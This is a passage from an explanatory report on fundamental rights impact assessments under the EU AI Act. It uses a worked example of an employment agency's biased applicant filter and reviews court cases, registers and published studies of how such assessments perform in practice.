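| Everyone contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. Even so, selection became more equal in the first three rows as recruiters did more of the work.

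One likely reason is that the Danish recruiters could search the whole database and find people the software had missed, whereas participants in the experiments could choose only from the candidates they were shown. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) likewise notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, so the employment agency has to show them the rejected applications.

Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that the extra time they spend overruling it does not harm their careers. The agency already has suitable cases in last year's files, where staff hired people the filter would have rejected and those people did the job well. It can mix 20 of these applications into the reviewers' normal work without telling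 them which ones. It should also hide the filter's score until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests checking how often reviewers correct the system, why, and how long they spend on each case. A high correction rate is not enough, because the corrections may be unfair. Someone also has to read a selection of cases.

An individual reviewer may also correct one mistake after another without seeing a pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) addresses this with an example of software that evaluates job applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the software's evaluation, while other staff watch the whole system and can stop it. The agency needs a similar division of work, with someone who compares the reviewers' corrections each month and has the power to switch off the filter.

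### Complaints and remedies

Reviewers will miss some mistakes, so applicants need a way to challenge these. They cannot do this if they do not know that software played a part or why it rejected them. The Council of Europe warns that people subject to profiling may lack clear information about how an organisation uses their data, the reasons for the result, its purpose and who else receives it.

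The agency's letter should therefore say that software assessed the application, which information counted against the applicant, and how to ask for a review. If the letter says "You did not list a forklift licence, which this job requires", the applicant can reply that she has one, whereas "Your score was below the required level" gives her nothing to answer. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

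*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends that someone other than the original decision-maker re-examine the case. This person must be able to change the result quickly. If a job starts in two weeks and a complaint takes six, the agency can offer an apology or money but not the job. It could keep one place open for a few days after sending the rejections, or promise that staff will consider successful complainants for the next similar contract.

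A small number of complaints is weak evidence that the filter works well. Applicants may not know about the procedure, or may fear that complaining will count against them next time. The agency learns more from how long complaints take to resolve, how many succeed and whether the same mistake happens again.

Applicants also need to be able to complain to a body outside the agency. ECNL lists the market surveillance authority, the courts and national human rights institutions. According to ENNHRI, Article 77 of the AI Act lets national human rights institutions request documentation about a system when they need it for their work. This could help an applicant who suspects discrimination but has only her rejection letter as evidence.

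### The zero questions

HUDERIA's "zero questions" help a team decide whether to build or use a system at all. The team considers them during triage and can return to them once it has a mitigation plan, or when it reviews a system already in use. Returning to them matters because safeguards change both the risks and the benefits.

| Question | The agency's answer at triage | Its answer after planning |
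|---|---|---|
| Is AI suitable for this problem, or would an existing method work better? | Nobody has compared them | A simple qualifications check might do as well, but nobody has tested it |
| Will the system meet the agency's needs? | Yes, it cuts reading by about 30% | Partly, because reviewing rejections takes time |
| Will its effects be fair across groups? | No, it rejects 45% of disabled applicants and 28% of others | More so, at 32% and 28% |
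| Are the data good enough? | The supplier gives no figures | Better, but the model still learned from past hiring decisions |
| Are there enough people and money for the safeguards? | Unknown | Yes, if the agency gives reviewers enough time |
| Could someone misuse the system or use it for another purpose? | The benefits office might want the results | The agency will forbid this in writing |

The first row is still the most difficult, because if a simple check would fill the contracts as quickly, the agency would be spending money on safeguards against a risk it did not need to take. ECNL also expects a good assessment to discuss less intrusive options, including "no AI", and to explain the choice.

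### Can benefits outweigh a violation?

The Council of Europe presents the zero questions as a way to judge whether a system's benefits "outweigh its risks". The objection to this is that benefits to some people cannot make up for violating other people's rights. If the filter unlawfully discriminates against disabled applicants, saving the agency thousands of hours does not make it lawful. The UN Guiding Principles similarly state that companies cannot offset a harm by doing good elsewhere.

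At HUDERIA's triage stage, the team compares benefits with risks and also considers whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. When it plans safeguards, the team has to take account of its legal obligations, which apply however large the benefits are. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, so it could not make an unlawful use lawful.

That answer is legally sound but less reassuring in practice. A team gets six questions to help it compare benefits and risks, but none to help it recognise an incompatible use. It may also count "additional social benefits" beyond the system's main purpose, which makes the benefits easier to inflate. The agency could claim, for example, that faster hiring shortens queues at public clinics.

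Under human rights law, benefits count only as one part of the proportionality test. The team should therefore first ask a lawyer which options are compatible with that law, and then compare benefits and risks only to choose among the lawful ones.

### Deploying, adding human review or stopping

An assessment can influence the decision to deploy only if stopping is a real possibility. In its announcement of the guide to FRIAs, ECNL says that an assessment must inform this decision and not just justify it afterwards.

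Amsterdam abandoned its Smart Check welfare model after a live pilot still showed bias, which shows that a public body can stop a project even at a late stage. The Participation Council's objections had not stopped the project, but the city acted on the measured results. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites a news report that Amazon also scrapped an internal recruiting tool that was biased against women, although nothing suggests that a human rights assessment prompted the decision.

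Public examples of a formal human rights assessment alone stopping an AI system are hard to find. This does not prove that it never happens, since Article 27 does not apply yet and an organisation has little reason to publish an assessment of a system it never launched.

The employment agency has three options.

If the revised filter were deployed without human review, it would reject 2,844 applicants a year (384 disabled and 2,460 others) and reduce the reading by about 28%. The automatic rejections would be unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies. If one in ten of the rejected applicants were qualified, about 280 qualified people a year would lose the chance of a job without anyone reading their applications.

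**Deploying with human review** would mean that staff check every rejection before the letter goes out. If a check takes half as long as reading an application in full, the time saved falls to about 14%. Rushing the checks would save more time but could reduce them to token review, which the GDPR does not accept.

If the agency dropped the filter, staff would read all the applications, perhaps with temporary help at busy times. This would remove the filter's risks but not those of staff decisions, and the agency has never checked staff rejections for bias.

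The team rules out deployment without review. The choice between the other two options is closer, because the 14% saving is small and temporary staff might achieve as much. The team therefore recommends testing a simple qualifications check on last year's applications before the agency signs the contract. If the check works as well as the filter, the agency should drop the filter, since it would be hard to argue that the extra risk is necessary.

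The team would accept a six-month trial on a third of vacancies, with staff reviewing every rejection, if the filter proves clearly better and either the supplier has closed the remaining four-point gap or the agency can justify it. The Council of Europe recognises gradual introduction as a safeguard in itself, because problems can be found while they affect fewer people. The agency's board, which did not choose the product, would have to accept the residual risk in writing. The deputy head of recruitment could switch the filter off at any time, but only the board could switch it back on.

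## Recording, publishing and checking the assessment

If the employment agency's board approves the six-month trial, it will sign a statement accepting the remaining risk. Two years later, an auditor, a judge or an applicant's lawyer may ask what the board knew when it signed. The people involved may have left by then, so the answer will have to come from the file.

### What an outsider should be able to reconstruct

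The Council of Europe expects a team to produce a mitigation plan and a record of its consultations, but an outsider needs more than that to follow the decision. The agency's file should include:

- the version of the model that the agency tested, the date, and the set of applications it used
- the counts behind each percentage, such as 384 of 1,200, so that someone else can redo the sums
- the rule for combining ratings, and the day on which the team chose it
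- disagreements about ratings, with each side's reasons
- the tests that the filter failed, and the options that the team turned down
- what nobody had found out, such as how often staff used to reject disabled applicants

Failed tests are the best evidence that the assessment changed anything, and the next team can use them to decide where to look when the supplier releases a new version. They are also what a team will be most tempted to leave out of the record. If the supplier later closes the four-point gap between disabled and other applicants, the earlier results may seem unnecessary.

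### What the authority receives and what the public sees

Under the AI Act, different readers get different parts of the agency's work.

| Material | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Trial data, interview notes and minutes | The agency, and anyone who obtains them through a freedom of information request |
| The completed FRIA template | The national market surveillance authority |
| A summary of the findings | Anyone, through the EU database of high-risk systems |

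Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the template or even reply. This fits the Act's origins in EU product safety law, under which manufacturers mostly check their own products before selling them and authorities step in later if something goes wrong. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) explains this background to national equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination.

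A public body must also register its use of a high-risk system in the EU database, with its contact details, a link to the provider's entry and a summary of its FRIA. ECNL points out that banks and insurers must carry out a FRIA but do not have to register their use. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person will therefore have no registered summary of the risks to read, unlike an applicant rejected by a public agency.

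The public learns least about systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which can contribute to an arrest or a deportation. Their entries go into a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain authorities can see. Under Article 49(4) of the Act, those entries do not include a FRIA summary.

The Act does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The agency could write only that it "identified the relevant risks and adopted appropriate measures", but this would be useless because readers would not learn what the risks or measures were. In about 60 words, it could instead publish the two rejection rates, explain that staff check every rejection, and give the address for complaints. ECNL expects a good summary to cover, in plain language, the findings, the safeguards and how to raise concerns.

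People who want more information can use freedom of information law. ECNL suggests asking the deployer first, because the Act's confidentiality rules apply to the supervisory authorities. A request can also cover minutes, internal guidance and procurement papers. If it is refused, it is worth asking for partial access before appealing.

### Registers in Canada and the Netherlands

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish the final results of their algorithmic impact assessment before a system goes into use, and to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The directive covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, but exempts national security systems. It does not apply to provinces or private companies.

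The Dutch Algorithm Register covers more kinds of public body but requires less of them. Municipalities, ministries and agencies can use it to describe their algorithms and link to any impact assessments. ECNL notes that the register includes simpler and lower-risk tools than the EU database will. Registration is voluntary for now, though the government intends to make it mandatory for algorithms with a significant impact.

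| | EU database | Canada | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Public bodies that use high-risk AI | Federal departments that automate decisions | Public bodies that choose to |
| What appears | A summary of the FRIA | All the questionnaire's results | A description, sometimes with a linked assessment |
| Would it have covered a rule like DUO's? | Possibly not, if the rule was not "AI" | Yes, at a federal department | Yes, if DUO had registered it |

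Canada's rule is the strongest because a department cannot withhold an embarrassing assessment. However, the published answers may show only that a department ticked "yes" to a question about testing for bias, and not what the test found. A Dutch authority that links to a full assessment gives readers much more information, but registration is voluntary, so an authority with something to hide can stay out of the register. A government could make registration compulsory and require authorities to publish their reasoning as well as the score.

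### How much to publish

Suppliers have a real interest in secrecy because competitors could learn from a detailed account of a model's inputs and weights. A supplier that expects publication may also tell its customers less. Police and fraud investigators worry that people will use the details to avoid detection. Members of the assessment team may not write down their doubts if they expect them to be published. Figures for small groups can also identify people. If a table shows that eight of twelve applicants in a narrow group failed, a former colleague may be able to guess who they were.

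Evasion is less of a concern for a recruitment filter than it seems. Applicants who learn that the filter looks for a forklift licence will mention theirs, which helps everyone. They will disguise career gaps if they learn that it marks those down, but an employer that fears such gaming has probably chosen a criterion only loosely connected to the job.

The best argument for publication is that it helps people seek a remedy. ENNHRI's *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (April 2025) starts from the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter. European courts have held that this right requires meaningful access to the information a person needs to challenge a decision. Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to set out their complaint mechanisms, but people can hardly use these without knowing what the system does. ENNHRI therefore wants deployers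 to publish FRIA findings in public registers. It would interpret exceptions for trade secrets and national security narrowly, and deployers relying on them would still have to publish the fullest version possible.

Publishing the assessment would also save other agencies work. If a second agency read that this filter penalised career gaps, it would test for that first and might ask the supplier for the corrected version before signing a contract.

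The employment agency can publish the whole assessment except the model's internal details, the interviewees' identities and any figures that could identify someone. It can also leave the minutes of its discussions unpublished but keep them for regulators and courts. A police force can justify withholding more, such as the exact signals that trigger an alert, but its case for withholding the error rates or the list of groups it considered seems weaker.

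### When to reopen an assessment

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology calls for a plan for iterative review, which continues until the organisation retires the AI system. It distinguishes changes in how people build and use the system from changes in the world around it. The organisation has to choose its own triggers and thresholds for review.

| Change | Example | How the agency would notice |
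|---|---|---|
| New version of the system | The supplier retrains the model | The contract requires notice, and the agency reruns last year's 10,000 applications |
| New use | A manager starts filtering applicants for permanent posts | Someone compares actual use with the assessment every quarter |
| Staff behaviour | Reviewers stop overruling the filter | The monthly count of corrections falls, and reviewers miss planted test cases |
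| Different applicants | A factory closes, and 300 people with old qualifications apply | Rejection rates for different groups move apart |
| New law | A court rules on automated rejections | The legal officer reviews the assessment |
| Harm | An applicant wins a discrimination complaint | The complaints officer reports it to the board |

Some of these changes can come from the agency's own safeguards. The Council of Europe warns that a new way of recording data can leave a model with an inaccurate picture of people. The agency's improved form now accepts short and part-time jobs, which hardly appeared in the applications used to train the model, so nobody knows how the model will handle them. The agency should therefore rerun its tests on applications made with the new form, even though it introduced the form to make the process fairer.

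Rerunning a fixed set of old applications is a good way to check a supplier's update, because any difference in the results must come from the model. Only figures from new applications can show whether the applicants have changed.

Live figures are also much less precise than they look. A trial on a third of vacancies would bring in about 1,670 applicants in six months, of whom about 200 would have declared a disability, or 33 a month. If the filter's true rejection rate for them is 32%, chance alone could produce between 5 and 16 rejections in a typical month. A manager who saw 5 rejections in March and 15 in April might order an investigation even though the underlying rate had not changed.

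Over the full six months, the measured gap between disabled and other applicants could differ from the true gap by about seven percentage points either way. The agency's pass mark is a gap of less than three points, so the trial cannot show whether the filter meets it, though it could show a return to the original gap of 17 points. The agency should use running totals to detect large changes and the 10,000 old applications to detect small ones, and read individual cases in between.

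These checks need data on disability, which EU law protects as a special category. Article 4a, added to the AI Act in 2026, allows organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include necessity, security, limits on reuse, and deletion. EDRi and its co-signatories fear that this will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and they doubt that replacing names with codes protects people enough. Their worry is reasonable for a supplier that wants health data from all its customers, but less so for an agency that compares rejection rates using disability data from a separate form that recruiters never see.

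Article 27 leaves updates to the deployer's judgement. ENNHRI reads the article together with the provider's duty of continuous risk management, and argues that deployers should repeat the FRIA periodically throughout the system's life. It is useful to add fixed dates to the list of triggers, because scheduled reviews can also pick up changes that nobody anticipated. The agency could schedule a review at the end of the trial and every year after that.

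### What rights bodies can obtain under Article 77

An organisation that monitors itself may still overlook a problem or prefer to ignore it. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, each member state designates outside bodies, including equality bodies and national human rights institutions, that can see the paperwork. In April 2025, ENNHRI counted at least 15 designated national human rights institutions, in 15 member states.

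As originally adopted, the article gave these bodies their own power to request and access documentation they needed for their work. If the documentation was not enough, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The authority must also tell them about a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights law, and must inform and cooperate with them when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights.

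According to EDRi, the 2026 amendments mean that rights bodies now get access to information and documents through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that wants the employment agency's FRIA would ask the authority, which should already have the completed template. If the equality body wants the supplier's technical documentation, the authority may have to obtain it first.

The change gives companies a single point of contact, and a supplier may well respond faster to an authority that can take its product off the market than to a small human rights institution. EDRi expects delay and weaker independence, especially when a rights body is examining police or migration authorities. A product regulator may also have little understanding of why an equality body needs particular figures. The arrangement will probably work well where the two institutions already cooperate and badly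 where the authority is short of staff.

According to one of the recitals, the amendments do not limit powers that a rights body has under other laws. Two EU directives from 2024 require member states to let equality bodies investigate possible discrimination and obtain the necessary information, with a compliance deadline of June 2026. An equality body with strong powers under national law may therefore not need Article 77 for a discrimination case, but a human rights institution looking into freedom of assembly might have no other powers to use.

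### What ENNHRI recommended

ENNHRI addressed its ten recommendations to the European Commission. It asked for a public consultation on the FRIA template and more detailed guidance to go with it. The draft template and notice of November 2026 at least partly meet both requests.

ENNHRI recommends that people with fundamental rights expertise take part in every FRIA, and worries that organisations will leave the assessment to their data protection officer to save time. It would measure impacts against the EU Charter, the European Convention and the case law of both European courts, and would prioritise very severe risks even when they are unlikely. It interprets "groups of persons" in Article 27 as allowing the assessment of collective harm, and would go beyond this to include effects on democracy and the environment. Its other recommendations cover consistency with existing international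 standards, participation, publication and regular review.

The most demanding recommendation is that a FRIA should first establish whether the organisation needs AI at all. ENNHRI suggests building HUDERIA's "zero questions" into the template. It cites Rotterdam, where assessors using the Dutch FRAIA tool concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because they doubted it could be transparent and lawful enough. This is one of the few public examples of a rights assessment leading to advice against a system.

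Article 27 gives the Commission limited room to ask about alternatives to the planned use, since its six elements start from that use. A template could still include such a question, and a deployer that left it blank would at least have to send a regulator a document showing the gap.

### Investigating a system already in use

Most assessment tools help an organisation anticipate the effects of a system. An equality body, by contrast, usually starts with a person who believes they have suffered discrimination and may not know that software was involved. The *European assessment methodology on algorithmic discrimination*, by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou, is written for such cases.

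The tool came out of a two-year project with equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal. Practitioners tried out a draft at a seminar in Brussels on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026), which describes it as a step-by-step tool for caseworkers. The final version appeared on 17 September. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) lists the main tasks as identifying the systems involved, gathering information, assessing it from legal and technical perspectives, and finding remedies.

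Suppose a woman who spent two years in medical treatment applies to the employment agency during the trial. The filter gives her a low score, a reviewer agrees, and she complains to the national equality body. The tasks could then proceed as follows.

**Identifying the system.** The caseworker finds out whether software was used, and at which stage. The rejection letter should mention it, and the EU database or a national register may list it. More than one part of the process may have caused the harm. If the old form had still been in use, its twenty-hour minimum could have harmed the applicant before the filter scored her. The caseworker should also consider the reviewer's decision.

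The caseworker asks for the FRIA, the rejection rates for different groups, the reviewers' corrections and the records of this application. The caseworker needs to act quickly because the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months unless other rules demand longer. If the agency refuses to disclose any information at all, that can count against it. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a national court may consider an employer's complete refusal to disclose information.

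The technical part of the assessment would include repeating the agency's calculations and running the woman's application again without the two-year gap. If her score rises sharply, the model is still penalising gaps in some form. The legal part is to determine whether this puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage and whether the requirements of the job justify it. The two parts have to be done together, because a statistician cannot decide which groups the law compares, and a lawyer may not notice that the date of a qualification reveals a gap.

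EU equality law helps claimants at this stage by shifting the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a case about an opaque pay system, the Court of Justice put the burden on the employer once the figures showed that women earned less on average. By analogy, an agency could lose a case because it cannot explain its filter's scores.

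The woman's remedy might be a fresh decision or compensation. But the same filter will have screened other applicants with gaps, most of whom will not have complained. A good outcome would also require the agency to correct the model, trace those applicants and reopen its impact assessment. The equality body could warn other agencies that use the software.

A good FRIA makes this work much quicker, because the caseworker can start from the agency's own figures. The assessment can also harm the agency's case if it shows that the board knew of a gap and accepted it. That may discourage some organisations from writing things down, although two judgments from 2020 suggest that keeping too few records is more dangerous.

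### Two judgments from 2020

Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI to link personal data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The legislation allowed 17 broad categories of data, and the authorities had used the system only in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society organisations and two individuals sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on the case on 5 February 2020.

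The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used machine learning, and the court could not find out. The authorities did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, and the legislation did not provide for an independent check, before each project, of whether using so much data was justified. The court also saw a risk of unintended discrimination against people on low incomes or with a migration background, which nobody outside the government could rule out.

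The state had carried out a data protection assessment when it drafted the SyRI legislation, but did not do a new one for each project. However, SyRI failed mainly because no outsider could verify the state's assurances, and a longer assessment that stayed secret would not have changed that.

In *Bridges*, decided on 11 August 2020, the paperwork itself was at fault. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this after the cameras had probably scanned his face twice. The police had written a DPIA, and the High Court had found it adequate. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales disagreed, and found three failings:

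- The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.
- The DPIA assumed that the use of the cameras complied with the right to private life. Because that was wrong, it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to deal with them.
- The police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as their equality duty required.

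The police had some figures on the people whom the software had matched with the list, but they had deleted the data on everyone else. Nobody could therefore calculate error rates for each group and determine whether the software was biased. The manufacturer would not reveal how it had trained the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own duty. It also held that having an officer check each match before approaching anyone was not enough to meet that duty.

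The police lost on that point because they had not tried to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. The case was decided under British law, so a European agency that relies on its supplier's word would face different legislation, but it would also lack its own evidence about bias.

### Signs of a hollow assessment

Readers can learn a good deal from the finished document alone, and its date is the easiest thing to check. ECNL considers an assessment weak if it reads like a justification for a decision already made, and a first version written after the organisation signed the contract is likely to be such a justification. A late date on an update is harmless if an earlier version exists.

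An assessment that rates every risk as low deserves suspicion, though the rating may be correct for a system such as a spelling checker. ECNL treats a conclusion such as "minimal risk" without evidence as a warning sign. A careful team that found little harm should be able to name the harms it looked for and the figures that support its conclusion. *Bridges* adds a related warning sign, evidence on bias that comes only from the supplier.

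Some assessments cover only privacy, which ECNL also lists as a sign of weakness. At the employment agency, such an assessment might describe encryption and storage periods at length without mentioning that disabled applicants were losing work.

A list of safeguards fails HUDERIA's accountability criterion if it has no names or job titles beside it. A reader can test whether anyone is responsible by finding out who has the authority to switch the system off, then asking that person whether they know they have it.

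## What trials and studies have found

A careful reader can often tell whether a single assessment is superficial. To judge whether assessments help in general, researchers need to know whether organisations complete them, whether they uncover real problems, and whether people fare better as a result. The employment agency, for example, could fill in every page and miss the effect of career gaps, or find the effect and launch the filter anyway. Studies so far provide a fair amount of evidence on completion, less on whether assessments uncover problems, and very little on whether people fare better.

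### Practice before the legal duty

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA, the EU's rights agency, interviewed 38 people about high-risk AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It published the results in December 2025. Twelve interviewees were experts, such as academics and staff of civil society organisations. The other 26 worked for providers or deployers of AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits, and some of them discussed the same system.

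None of the 26 did a structured assessment of fundamental rights. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and risks to the business. A provider of employment software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data and regarded these as risk management, though it did not call them that. A deployer of software for researching asylum seekers' home countries said it was an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and equal treatment, which makes the premise unlikely to be tested.

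The interviewees also overlooked rights at the centre of their own field.

| Area | Providers and deployers interviewed | A relevant right that none of them mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | Liberty, if a system contributes to a decision to detain someone |
| Education | 5 | The right to education |
| Employment | 4 | The right to engage in work |
| Law enforcement | 3 | The presumption of innocence |
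| Public benefits | 8 | The right to social security |

These groups are very small, but the same thing happened in all five areas, so who agreed to talk probably doesn't explain it.

Some interviewees recognised more impacts when the researchers prompted them. The provider of a system that detects asylum seekers' dialects first said that it posed no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that its results might influence the asylum decision. An expert said that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. This is modest evidence that well-chosen questions help people find impacts. However, the interviewers could follow up on an unconvincing answer, which is not possible with a form.

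Awareness of risks to rights did not reliably lead to action. In a similar study in 2020, FRA had found little awareness of rights other than privacy and data protection. By 2025 more people knew about discrimination, but their assessments had not necessarily improved. One employer measured its system's bias by gender and age but introduced no new measures or policies as a result. By contrast, an education deployer saw that its software might underrate children who spoke another language at home. It got the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools record which pupils were learning the language. It did this without a formal fundamental rights assessment, so a study that counted only completed forms would have missed the change.

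FRA could rarely find out why an organisation had chosen a safeguard or whether anyone had tested it. One employer removed applicants' addresses because they can reveal social class, and used distance to the workplace instead. That may work, but distance can reveal some of the same information, and it was one of the three factors in DUO's rule. Another employer had found that ten measures of bias "can tell 10 different stories".

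Many interviewees wanted a template or questionnaire, though those in law enforcement disagreed about whether a fundamental rights assessment was necessary. One provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because too few customers had shown interest in fundamental rights. A public agency that requests evidence before buying a system may therefore influence the supplier as well as inform its own decision.

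FRA proposes four steps for an effective assessment. The team describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people it could affect, and then assesses and reduces the harm to their rights. Finally, it decides whether the remaining interference is necessary and proportionate, considering ways to reach the same goal without AI. Every assessment should cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, followed by the rights that matter most in the particular field. This advice is sensible, but FRA based it on its earlier research and its analysis of the AI Act, and did not compare assessments that had worked with others that had failed.

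The interviews took place almost three years before the duty in Article 27 applies, so the lack of structured assessments was not a breach of that article. The sample is small, and FRA had trouble finding people willing to take part. The findings are most useful as a baseline. If repeat interviews in 2028 produced the same answers, the duty would have made little difference to practice.

### Fifteen Dutch trials

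FRA's interviews mostly covered organisations that had not used a fundamental rights tool, but researchers in the Netherlands studied organisations that had. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen projects in which public bodies tried the first version of the Dutch FRAIA during 2023. Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government team of technology specialists, guided the sessions. Eight projects came from municipalities, and the others included two from provincial governments and one each from the tax administration and the military police.

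The standard five hours, usually spread over two or three days, were ample for many projects but too short for several, particularly when participants still had choices to make about the algorithm. Between three and twenty people attended each session. If everyone stayed for the full five hours, this took 15 to 100 hours of staff time, excluding preparation. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight people. In large groups, a few participants led the discussion while the rest just sat in, and small groups sometimes had nobody to raise a critical question.

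The participants included lawyers, data scientists, privacy officers, managers and suppliers. The list of roles also has one entry for "citizen" and one for a user of the algorithm, but some organisations doubted that a citizens' panel would add anything. Outside developers helped to answer technical questions. Several found the work very time-consuming and said they would have to charge the client for it. An agency that wants its supplier to take part should therefore put this in the contract.

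Participants liked the process, including those who were sceptical at first. They learned how colleagues from other professions had made decisions about the algorithm, and one organisation said the sessions had revealed issues it needed to act on. In some projects the team found no interference with fundamental rights but did find ethical problems that a narrower assessment might have ended too soon to raise. These problems were serious enough to take back to the people responsible.

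Changes after the trial are much harder to establish. Almost all the organisations chose an algorithm they had already built or put into use, so they were mainly checking whether they had dealt with its risks. Utrecht's facilitators did not, in principle, have access to the completed documents. The published report gives feedback anonymously and does not identify any system that an organisation altered or abandoned because of the trial. Participants said they gained insights, which is evidence that the discussions were worthwhile but does not establish that anyone received a fairer decision.

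The evidence on completion is also limited. One project was still unfinished when the report appeared, and Rijks ICT Gilde told organisations in the intake form that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment during the trial. There was often too little time to examine data quality or the algorithm's performance in detail. This matters because discussion alone cannot reveal some harms, such as the discrimination at DUO.

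The organisations also had more help than most will get. Either two supervisors from Utrecht or a group from Rijks ICT Gilde, usually of three people, supported each project, and some participants doubted they could manage alone. All the organisations had volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues point out that volunteers were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. The organisers first invited only municipalities, widened the invitation because too few applied, and still struggled to fill the places. Utrecht was also evaluating its own tool, and Iris Muis, one of the tool's authors, co-wrote the report.

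A later journal article, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), presents lessons from fifteen Dutch assessments facilitated under the same ministry commission. It is peer-reviewed, but it should not count as independent confirmation of the findings.

The clearest change was to the tool itself. Most organisations complained that it duplicated their data protection impact assessment, and some found its 95 pages daunting. In *FRAIA in Action* (2024), a Government of the Netherlands interview about the trials, Straatman suggested separating the questions from the explanations and aligning the tool with the AI Act, and the 2026 version does both.

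Straatman also said that the assessment was often done only once. Rotterdam was an exception. The city screens each algorithm to decide whether it needs a full assessment, and someone must approve the results and be accountable for them. This arrangement probably makes people more likely to act on the findings than any improvement to the questions would, although the trials did not test this.

### Catalonia's worked cases

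The Catalan project that piloted Mantelero's model published four cases to show how to carry out an assessment. The Dutch report, by contrast, describes how the sessions went but not what the teams wrote about each algorithm.

According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), a network of data protection officers led by the authority and Mantelero developed and tested the model for assessing impacts on fundamental rights. Eleven officers took part, and the cases concern real AI systems. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) is the Croatian version of the guide. Its authors include staff of two Catalan universities, the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat.

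Published cases let readers check the reasoning, which a summary of participants' opinions does not. Someone who disagrees with a "medium" rating can see which facts the assessor relied on and argue for a different rating. The employment agency could also use a published case as an example for its first assessment.

But four cases cannot show how the model performs in ordinary use. The authors had helped to develop it, and Mantelero was available to explain what he meant. A stronger test would give the same system to several teams that had no part in the project, then compare the impacts they found. If one team noticed a problem with disabled applicants and three others did not, the results would depend too much on who was using the method.

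The Catalan Data Protection Authority also reports that many bodies, including the Catalan government, are incorporating the model into their plans for governing AI. This is evidence of interest, reported by the organisation promoting the model. It doesn't show that these bodies have completed assessments, or that the assessments have improved decisions about pupils or patients. The working group was still inviting new cases when the authority presented the model in Brazil, so the evidence may grow. A published case in which the assessment led an organisation to give up a system would be especially useful.

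### HUDERIA's expert meetings

HUDERIA has less evidence behind it than the Dutch or Catalan tool. Nobody appears to have published trial results on how many organisations used it, how long they took or what they changed.

At a meeting in Strasbourg on 12–13 February 2026, the Council of Europe consulted experts and practitioners on whether the method is practical, according to its *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026). They discussed the COBRA resources, including workflows, documentation, the division of responsibilities and procedures for complaints. On the second day they turned to an online version of HUDERIA and a study of what private companies need from it.

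The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for a company to admit that it found the questions confusing, but outsiders cannot tell whether praise for the method came from people who had used it on a real system or from people who had helped write it.

Expert discussion can find unclear questions and gaps in a list of rights, but it is a poor substitute for a trial in which a recruitment manager, a lawyer and a data scientist try to complete the assessment in a working week. HUDERIA particularly needs such a trial because teams can choose which elements to use, and nobody knows which ones they will skip when short of time.

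An online tool could help to answer that question by recording, with users' consent, which sections they complete, how long these take and how often they return to an assessment after launch. These records would give the Council of Europe good evidence on completion, but it would still have none on whether the answers were right.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada's rule for federal departments took effect in April 2019, so researchers have more years of practice to study there than in the EU. Compliance began slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme.

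Use of the questionnaire has since spread. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) found that the departments and agencies using it included the federal police and those responsible for employment, transport and veterans. The World Privacy Forum interviewed government officials and people who use the assessments for the paper. Interviews can show how departments approach the assessments, but not what share of departments comply.

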